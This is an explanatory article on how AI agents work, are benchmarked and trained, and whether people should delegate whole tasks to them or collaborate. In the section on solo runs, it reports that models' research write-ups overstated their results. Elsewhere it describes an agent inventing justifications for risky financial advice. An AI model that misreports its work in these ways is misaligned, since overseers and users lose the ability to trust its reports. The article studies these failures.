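# Human-Agent Collaboration on Complex Knowledge Tasks

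## How AI agents turn a task description into an output

Human-agent collaboration is the division of work between people and AI agents. An AI agent is a system built around a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser, a folder of files or a program that runs code. Most agents work by delegation, in which a person writes a task description and the agent works alone to produce an output, such as a changed program or a travel itinerary. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) find this pattern in products that automate web browsing, such as Manus and OpenAI's Operator, and in coding tools such as Cursor. They argue that delegation serves people badly when the work calls for human judgment, learning and creativity. That claim is disputed, and judging it takes some knowledge of how agents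 work and how developers test and train them.

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a huge body of writing to predict the next token, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Without tools, the model can only turn one text into another. If someone asks it for last night's football results, it can only guess, because its training data stops some months back.

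### The agent loop

To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap a second program around it, the harness, which feeds text to the model and carries out the actions that the model's replies call for. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness builds a prompt. It joins the person's task description to some standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few facts about the computer, such as the current folder.
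2. The model receives the prompt and produces a reply, which may include reasoning: a stretch of text that works through what to do next.
3. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the harness runs it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and replies again.
5. When a reply contains no tool call, only a message for the person, the loop stops and control goes back to the person.

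An agent can make hundreds of tool calls between receiving a request and sending its final message. The calls and their results must all fit in the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when the prompt gets too long. Often the person mainly wanted the files the agent changed along the way, rather than the final message.

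*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this alternation of reasoning and action. At step $t$, an agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the record of everything it has observed ($o$) and done ($a$). A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action. *ReAct* enlarges the set of actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action from $L$, called a thought, has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context and so affects what the model does next.

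Researchers gave PaLM, a 2022 Google model, three actions on Wikipedia (search for a page, look up a phrase on it, finish with an answer) and compared it with the same model reasoning from its prompt alone. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, the version with tools got 60.9% right and the version without got 56.3%. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page, the version with tools did slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%. The researchers then labelled a sample of the HotpotQA failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures without tools and none with them. But faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same step, accounted for 47% of failures with tools and only 16% without. Unhelpful search results accounted for another 23% of failures with tools. Models are still given tools for the same reason, so that they can look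 things up instead of guessing.

Standalone models and tool-using agents look alike to the person using them, who asks a question and gets an answer. Shen and colleagues therefore put both under one paradigm. They differ in what happens between the question and the answer, where the person is not involved.

Bolin notes that the loop's closing message may be a follow-up question, so an agent can stop early and ask the user. Agents tend to work straight through to an output, probably more because of how developers score them than because of the loop itself.

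### How scoring reinforces the pattern

Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way to mark them. For code, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It kept 2,294 tasks, each from a change that resolved a reported issue and made at least one failing test pass. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and produces a change. A marking program applies the change and runs the tests, and the task counts as solved if they all pass. The best model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks vetted by engineers, had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).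 OpenAI had by then stopped reporting the score, because models had seen some of the answers in training and many of the tests they still failed were faulty.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Annotators wrote 812 tasks for these sites, such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo. A program checks the agent's answer or, for tasks that change something, inspects the site to see whether the change went through. The best agent tested completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%.

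Marking by outcome was an improvement on many earlier tests, which compared an agent's actions with a reference sequence and so failed agents that reached the goal by another route. But *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) points out that outcome scores can hide whether the steps along the way matched what the user intended. In both benchmarks, the person also has no role after the task description is given, so an agent that asked a question would get no answer.

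The choice of tasks has the same effect. *DuMateBench* (2026) started from real sessions on a commercial agent platform and kept only tasks that were well specified, solvable and possible to evaluate independently. A fair test probably requires this selection, but the resulting scores describe work that already suits delegation. By contrast, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 audit of the harder SWE-Bench Pro, notes that people wrote GitHub issues for other people, often in the middle of long exchanges between a project's maintainers and contributors. It estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the description leaves out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.

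Developers also train models on outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *The Past Is Not Past* (2026), the dominant version relies on rewards that a program can verify, because the signal is simple. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, adds that the method is cheap to scale up because only the final answer needs checking.

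*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents a clear case. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics, coding and logic problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for setting the answer out in the right format. The quality of the reasoning earned nothing. For each question the model produced a group of $G = 16$ answers, and the training program gave answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage of

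$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

An answer that scores above its group's average has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The advantage is calculated for the attempt as a whole. According to *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), the usual methods apply a single final reward to every token, so a careful check and a pointless search earn the same credit if the answer is right. For general requests with no answer key, DeepSeek trained another model to score helpfulness and applied that score only to the final summary.

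A question that leads to a better output would still raise the agent's score, provided that training includes someone to answer it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, report that training tasks sell for roughly $200 to $2,000 each and consist of a prompt and a grader. They also report growing interest in tasks with several exchanges between agent and user. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) illustrates the extra work involved. It trained a model against a simulated user, a program that knows what the person really wants. It also added a reward for each clarifying question to the reward for the final answer, based on how much the exchange raised the likelihood of the correct answer. Even then, the extra reward can't be applied to an attempt in which the model asks no questions.

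### A task that suits delegation

One SWE-bench Verified task concerns a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's check on new usernames wrongly accepted names that ended in a line break. The code compared each name with a pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of the text and the spot just before a final line break.

Suppose a developer hands this bug to an agent, along with a test that submits such a name and fails because Django accepts it. The agent searches the project for the username check and opens the file. It identifies the dollar sign as the cause and replaces it with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the string. It runs the new test, which now passes, then runs the older tests in case the edit broke something else. The agent reports back, and the developer glances at the two changed lines and accepts them.

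Delegation works here for reasons that have little to do with how capable the agent is:

- **The person can state the goal beforehand.** A sentence and a test cover all of it.
- **The result is cheap to check.** The computer runs the tests, and the edit is short enough to read.
- **The person needs only the result.** The developer wants a username check that works, and loses little by not having found the dollar sign in person.

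These conditions are inferred from the example and from what benchmark builders select for, not established by experiment, and even small programming jobs meet them to varying degrees. In another SWE-bench Verified task, the description and the hidden tests define different goals. The description asks that a diagram-drawing tool show the type of each variable, but the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently.

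### Where knowledge work strains the conditions

Knowledge work produces analysis, advice, design, writing or discovery. Some of it easily meets all three conditions. For example, Barber and Denain mention a spreadsheet task, a table of revenue by region, that a program can mark against a reference solution. But much knowledge work is harder to check, because there is no test suite for something like a market analysis. In a hypothetical scenario from Shen and colleagues, a data scientist asks an agent to analyse a survey of coffee drinkers, gets back a full report with hundreds of lines of code, and misses the incorrect assumptions the report rests on.

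Judgment is the ability to make decisions that have more than one defensible answer, where the choice depends on the values and assumptions of whoever makes it. These decisions are even harder to check with little effort, because there is no single right answer. The right amount of risk in a financial plan for a client with a new house and a new baby, for example, depends on the client. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) explains that agent benchmarks largely assume the correct outcome of a request doesn't depend on who makes it. Programming also requires judgment. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests while some make better design trade-offs.

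When a person wants to learn, meaning to make a lasting gain in what they know or can do, the result alone may not be enough. A student who hands homework to an agent may get every answer right without understanding any of them.

Creativity is making something both new and worthwhile. The difficulty in creative work is stating the goal beforehand. A designer who could fully describe the finished poster would already have designed most of it, and people often find out what they want by seeing a draft they dislike.

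How to handle these strains depends partly on how one pictures the division of work. In *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) borrowed a scale from self-driving cars, in which people do every step, the agent does every step, or the agent does most steps and a person takes over where needed. In their notation, the action at step $t$ is either $\text{Human}(q, s_t)$ or $\text{Agent}(q, s_t)$, where $q$ is the task and $s_t$ is the history so far. This model is useful, but it keeps $q$ fixed throughout, and whether the task should stay fixed is one of the points in dispute.

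There are three views on how people and agents should share work. Supporters of delegation think people should hand over whole tasks, and they cite agents' results on professional benchmarks. Others want developers to build agents as collaborators, so that the person and the agent both shape the goal and the work as it proceeds. Supporters of agent-led work want the agent to plan and run the task and ask people for specific contributions, such as a missing fact or a decision.

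## The case for delegating whole tasks

Supporters of delegation argue that it saves human attention, which is scarce. A developer can run as many copies of an agent as the computing budget allows, day and night, but can follow only one of them closely. When an agent needs a person to work with it, that person's working hours limit how much gets done. If the agent can finish a task alone, the same person can have several tasks under way and spend time only on describing them and reviewing the results.

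Many people already work this way. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. The researchers are OpenAI staff or paid contractors, and they measured what users asked Codex to do, not how often it succeeded.

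The time this saves is harder to estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded, and METR divided that estimate by the time each person had spent with the agent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran at least 2.3 agents in parallel on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time.

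METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound. People give agents the jobs they expect agents to do well, including some they would not otherwise have done. Time spent on other work also lowers the gain over a full day. Someone who codes at four times the usual speed for four hours and then sits in meetings for four hours has done 20 hours' work in 8, a gain of 2.5 times. The sample has seven people and one clear outlier, so the link between parallel agents and time saved may be due to that one person.

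Delegation may also let people deliver work they don't know how to do. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub before and after their first recorded use of Claude Code. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About two-thirds of the rise remained when the researchers excluded every change that listed Claude as a co-author. They don't consider a causal effect settled, because some developers may have installed the agent after deciding to write an app in an unfamiliar language. Their model also gives delegated output no value unless the developer can specify and verify it.

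### When handing over a task saves time

A little algebra shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a task takes a person $h$ hours by hand, describing it to an agent takes $s$ hours, and checking the result takes $v$ hours. The agent succeeds with probability $p$. If it fails, the person notices and does the task by hand. On average, delegation saves time when

$$s + v + (1-p)h < h, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s + v < ph$$

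The agent's running time is left out because the person can do something else meanwhile. Supporters of delegation expect better models to raise $p$, better prompts and reusable instructions to lower $s$, and automatic checks to lower $v$. The main weakness is the assumption that the person notices a failure. The loss from an unnoticed mistake can far exceed $h$.

OpenAI has estimated $p$ for its own researchers' tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", measured how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes'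 *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

At a 46% success rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time on average if describing it and checking the result take less than 83 minutes in total. At March's rate, the limit would have been 41 minutes. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability.

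Success also depends on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A team that decides what to delegate from the average success rate will hand over some work it should have kept. Still, in response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would rather give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, than lose frontier coding agents.

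### Solo runs as a measure of progress

Delegation also makes agents easier to measure. When a person helps, the score reflects that person's skill and patience as well as the agent's ability. When agents work alone, they all get the same task description, so researchers can compare successive models over several years.

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve to the results. If difficulty depends on the logarithm of human time $t$, the chance of success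 is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p = 0.8$ gives $T_{80} = T_{50} / 4^{1/\beta}$, so the horizon shrinks when the user needs more reliability.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may run for more or less than two hours, and its chance of success varies from one two-hour task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

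The horizon has grown very quickly. In METR's original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026, and uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase every year.

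The trend is more reliable than any single figure on it. In its January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the others. Most human times in the new suite are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis with this kind of uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

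Equal steps along the scale aren't equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this helps the case for delegation, because the recent gains all come from the harder part of the scale.

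A bigger problem is that horizons may not carry over fully to actual jobs. METR writes self-contained tasks that a program can score, and its human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. He found that at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine at Google.

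The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts a task as a success when the agent finishes it without human help, rather than when its work passes a scoring program. But that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap, which suggests that records of similar past work are a better guide for delegating than a general time horizon.

### Professional work outside software

Two tests from autumn 2025 tried to cover a wider range of jobs. For *GDPval*, OpenAI had experienced professionals from 44 occupations turn their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering drawing. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared an AI output with a human one, without knowing which was which. They rated the output of the best model when the test launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in just under half of the comparisons.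 In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for its GPT-5.2.

The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, had a very different result. It used 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architecture, video and game development. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent when the index launched, met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The projects were much longer than most *GDPval* tasks, and many required visual or audio files that agents of the time handled badly.

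Today's models are far stronger, so neither set of scores is a guide to what agents can do now. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) is more useful. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work and judged them by the standard it expects of employees. None met it, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. One employer's tasks and standard can't represent all knowledge work, but this is a demanding and realistic test of delegation, because repairing an agent's output takes up the attention that delegation is meant to save.

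### Mathematics and physics from a single prompt

The most impressive examples of AI working alone come from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

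Making headway on 9% of assignments is extraordinary in mathematics, though it would be unacceptable for an assistant in most offices. Failed attempts do little damage. They use computing time but almost no human time, since a single prompt is quick to write. When a proof is machine-checkable, software can confirm each step, but a person still has to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one. Mathematicians still have to read the papers that came without machine-checkable proofs.

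There is a similar result in physics, with a much higher success rate. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

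In each of these successes, someone other than the agent had already set the question, and the answer could be checked against something outside the agent, such as a proof checker or an expert's solution. The same is true of the software tasks behind METR's original time horizons. The agent never had to decide which question was worth asking, which is a large part of research.

### Where solo runs fell short

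Agents have done much worse when that decision, or the choice of approach, was left open. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering on both, but the researchers who had originally answered the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and these researchers may have been harsh on work that differed from their own, but they were also best placed to notice a flaw.

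Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports a numerical result, which is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. So a measurable goal isn't enough for a model to succeed on its own, since these models had one and could test their attempts but didn't find a good enough idea.

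Their write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. A manager who read only the write-ups would have been misled, because finding the problem meant examining the experiments. This raises $v$, the effort of checking, in the same kind of work where $p$ is low.

METR's November update provides similar evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train models for such work because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

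Supporters of delegation reply that these results come from particular generations of models and that newer models do better. They have repeatedly been right about tasks with automatic scoring, such as SWE-bench's. There are signs of similar progress on less well-defined tasks. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, though METR still found nothing it could use.

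Other evidence for the reply is weaker than it looks. Epoch tried two newer models on its training-method task, and they did better without fully solving it. But both already knew of the human method, so their scores are little evidence that they could have invented it. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is good evidence that newer models make people faster, but it doesn't show how either model would do alone, and the goal was again a single number set in advance.

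Present evidence doesn't justify assuming that agents will stay bad at open-ended research. The time-horizon chart is a poor basis for estimating how fast they might improve at it, though, because METR has only a few tasks that depend heavily on judgment, too few to support a forecast.

### The work that delegation leaves to people

Even the companies that delegate most keep people involved. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI said in its September report that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy systems. A researcher who delegates a task still has to define it, monitor it and decide whether to accept the result.

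Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied this remaining work in *The Work Behind Delegation*. They watched 19 experienced developers use their usual coding agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw how they had supervised the agent. The researchers compared these diagrams with an older framework by Sheridan, who had studied people supervising autopilots and industrial robots. In that framework, a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome.

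Supervising an agent is somewhat different. The plan is already in ordinary language, so it doubles as the first instruction and developers don't need a separate teaching step. They often stop watching while the agent runs, which makes the final review more important. They also store what they learn in files that the agent will read next time.

The table lists the seven stages that Park and colleagues ended up with. In a second part of their study, they looked for descriptions of supervision in Reddit discussions among developers. The right-hand column gives the number of excerpts about each stage in a random sample of 30 threads.

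| Stage | What the developer does | Excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and criteria for success, often over several drafts | 204 |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits as it works | 73 |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | 74 |
| Review | Reads the changes, runs tests and tries out the result | 366 |
| Teach | Sends the agent a correction | 127 |
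| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | 40 |
| Update assets | Records lessons and preferences for future tasks | 230 |

After a correction, the agent resumes work and the developer goes back to monitoring or waiting, then reviews again. If the developer spots a fundamental problem during the run, the cycle restarts with a new plan. About a third of the excerpts concern review, though this measures how much developers write about it, not how long it takes.

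After the code passed its tests, developers still checked whether the agent had added work that nobody wanted and whether the code was well written. One complained of "lazy, sloppy, repetitive, and overly defensive code" even with good tests in place. Others read the changes mainly so they would still understand their own system. Automatic tests can reduce the work of checking that code functions correctly, but they don't help developers much with understanding it.

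The developers on Reddit found ways to reduce this work, and their methods are the best practical support for the claim that better prompts and checks can close the remaining gaps. Many put most of their effort into the plan. Some had an agent question them about a feature until it had no questions left. Others listed the files the agent could edit and what it must leave alone, or had one company's model write the plan and another's criticise it until the two agreed. One developer reported that, with a tight enough plan, the whole job could run "in literally one pass". Most of these accounts come from forums devoted to coding agents, where enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

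Plans have limits, however. One of the 19 developers said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent", because the agent fills some gaps by guessing and the developer sees those guesses only at review. This happened even though Park and colleagues had chosen tasks with clearly defined goals. Delegation is still worthwhile if the review is quick and the developer reads the result critically instead of deferring to the agent, but it takes more human attention than the phrase "hand over the task" suggests.

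How people delegate in other occupations hints at where the planning gets too hard. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) measures how closely about 888,000 skill files from GitHub match nearly 18,000 descriptions of what people do in American occupations. Skill files are written instructions for an agent on how to do a particular kind of job. The match gets closer as pay rises among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but weaker among those that require a master's degree or more. The people who publish these files are mostly early adopters with technical skills, so the pattern may partly reflect which occupations they know.

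Lee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the drop at the top. The work may be hard to write down in advance, or well-paid professionals may have more freedom to put off writing it down. Only the first would be a lasting obstacle to delegation, and the researchers can't distinguish between the two with their data.

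## The case for building agents as collaborators

Supporters of collaboration argue that nobody could write a complete plan at the start of many tasks, because people often don't yet know what they want. Shen and colleagues give two reasons: people revise their goals as they learn more, and a request often stands in for a larger aim that the person hasn't stated. An agent that treats the first description as final can finish the job and still produce something of little use. They want developers to build agents that keep the person involved throughout, and to judge those agents partly by how much the person's effort improves the result.

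Shen and colleagues wrote this as a position paper, so it argues for a change of direction and gives some supporting evidence. The latest version, from July 2026, makes the same argument under a new title, *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### Five cases

The argument begins with the data scientist who asked for an analysis of a coffee survey. Besides missing the report's faulty assumptions, the data scientist can't work out what to ask next, because the code, charts and conclusions arrive at once. Regional differences in taste and some odd prices go unnoticed. Shen and colleagues think the agent should have worked through the data in smaller steps and shown its assumptions at each one.

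In the travel case, an American tourist asks a web agent to plan seven days in Rome. The agent quickly produces an itinerary but doesn't explain why it includes some sights and leaves out others. The tourist doesn't know Rome well enough to judge the plan, so they ask a string of questions. The agent answers badly, misreads what the tourist wants and brings in material from unreliable sites. The tourist gives up and plans the trip by hand.

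The financial client with the new house and baby tells an agent about their income and goals, and the agent gives detailed advice on investments and insurance. After talking to colleagues, the client realises that the original answers about risk were wrong for the household. When the client asks for more cautious advice, the agent contradicts itself and makes up reasons for risky investments.

An agent gives step-by-step answers to a high school student who is stuck on mathematics homework, without checking what the student understands. The student hands in the answers and does badly in later tests.

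In the last case, a mathematics professor used several models to help prove a new theorem. The models produced many attempts, most with subtle errors. One conjecture led to a useful idea, but the professor later concluded that working alone would have been faster, because checking the flawed attempts took so long.

The first four cases are illustrative scenarios, and the fifth is one professor's recollection. Shen and colleagues didn't count how often such failures happen or test whether a collaborative agent would have avoided them.

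Some of the failures also come more from weak models than from delegation. An agent that contradicts itself or offers false proofs will do poorly however people work with it, and better models make these mistakes less often. The mathematics case is the most outdated, given what OpenAI's unreleased model has since achieved, mostly from single prompts.

Other failures would occur even with a perfect model, and they are the strongest argument for collaboration. No agent can work out how much risk a family can bear from a form that the client filled in wrongly, and a student given flawless homework answers still cannot do the next exercise.

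A supporter of delegation could reply that the client only needs to delegate again with a corrected form. That might well be enough for the financial plan, provided the agent handles the new request properly. It works less well for the data scientist, who doesn't know that anything needs correcting.

New events can also change a user's goals. Ma and Mandal (2025), in *Rethinking Human – AI Agent Collaboration for the Knowledge Worker*, describe a company that is negotiating to buy another when a lawsuit threatens one of the target's key patents. The buyer may now want to go back to investigating the target, change the terms or drop the deal. An agent following the original plan would have to guess how much the lawsuit matters to the buyer. Ma and Mandal want the agent to stop when this happens, question the lawyer working on the deal and draw up a new plan. They haven't tested this. An agent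 could also do it by following a simple rule to report major surprises, which would involve much less collaboration than working together throughout.

### Measuring what a user's effort achieves

Shen and colleagues named their framework, collaborative effort scaling, after scaling laws in machine learning, which relate a model's performance to the amount of data and computing power used in training. The input is user effort, which includes reading the agent's output, working out how it got there and answering its questions. The framework's output is joint utility, the value of what the person and the agent achieve together. This value can increase even if the draft doesn't change, for example when the agent clears up the person's misunderstanding.

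One proposal is that agents should have two properties. The first, interaction sustainability, means that more effort from the user produces more value. The second, maximum usability, means that the agent keeps the user engaged for as long as the task needs. On this view, an agent fails seriously if the user leaves in frustration, even if it would have produced an excellent result ten minutes later.

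To measure this, they record a session as a sequence of actions

$$a = [a_1^{(l_1)}, a_2^{(l_2)}, \ldots, a_T^{(l_T)}]$$

where the label $l_t$ is $H$ if the human took action $t$ and $A$ if the agent did. Handoffs between the two divide the sequence into rounds. One round might consist of a message from the user, ten searches by the agent and a revised itinerary. The session has an initial stage, which lasts until the agent produces its first substantial draft, and then a refinement stage.

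Let $U_k^{(i)}$ be the utility after round $k$ of task $i$, with $N$ tasks in all. The first measure, overall utility, is the average of each session's best round:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k U_k^{(i)}$$

It stands for the most an agent could offer a user with unlimited time. Refinement gain is the improvement from the first draft, which arrives in round $k'_i$, to the best round:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \max_k U_k^{(i)} - U_{k'_i}^{(i)} \right)$$

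Usability drop measures what is lost when a user runs out of patience. A user with tolerance $\tau$ quits after $\tau$ rounds without satisfactory progress, at round $k_{i,\tau}$, when the session would otherwise have continued to round $K_i$:

$$D@\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( U_{k_{i,\tau}}^{(i)} - U_{K_i}^{(i)} \right)$$

Suppose an agent produces a draft in the first round, and the draft scores 0.50, 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70 over five rounds. The overall utility is 0.70 and the refinement gain is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A user who quits after one round without progress leaves after round two with a draft that scores 0.50, so $D@1$ is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. A user who quits only after two such rounds in a row stays to the end and loses nothing.

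Overall utility and refinement gain are both based on the best round, so they may not reflect a later decline. If the scores had been 0.50, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, both measures would be the same as before, even though the last draft scored no better than the first. A real user could go back to the second draft, but only if they recognised it as the best one. Refinement gain also can't be negative, even if every revision makes the draft worse.

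### Collaborative Gym

Shen and colleagues tried out their measures in a test environment from *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024). Its three tasks are planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data. In each, the person and the agent share a workspace that either can change. In the related-work task, they share a library of papers and a text editor, but each has a private search window. Besides taking the usual actions, such as searching or editing, the agent can also send a message or wait.

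The person and the agent don't have to take turns. The person can send three messages in a row or edit the draft while the agent is searching. To make this possible, the software notifies both sides when the shared workspace changes, but only the owner when a private window changes. It also notifies the recipient of each message, and everyone if nothing has happened for a while.

Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first works alone. The second does the same work but can also send messages and wait. The third, the planning agent, adds a step before each action in which the model decides whether to work on the task, send a message or do nothing.

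The first test paired the agents with a simulated user, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which knew things the agents didn't, such as a budget limit. Each agent had 30 steps. Among sessions that produced an output, the planning agent scored higher than the solo agent in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the planning agent averaged 0.682 on travel plans, compared with 0.577 for the solo agent, and 0.736 on related-work sections, compared with 0.617.

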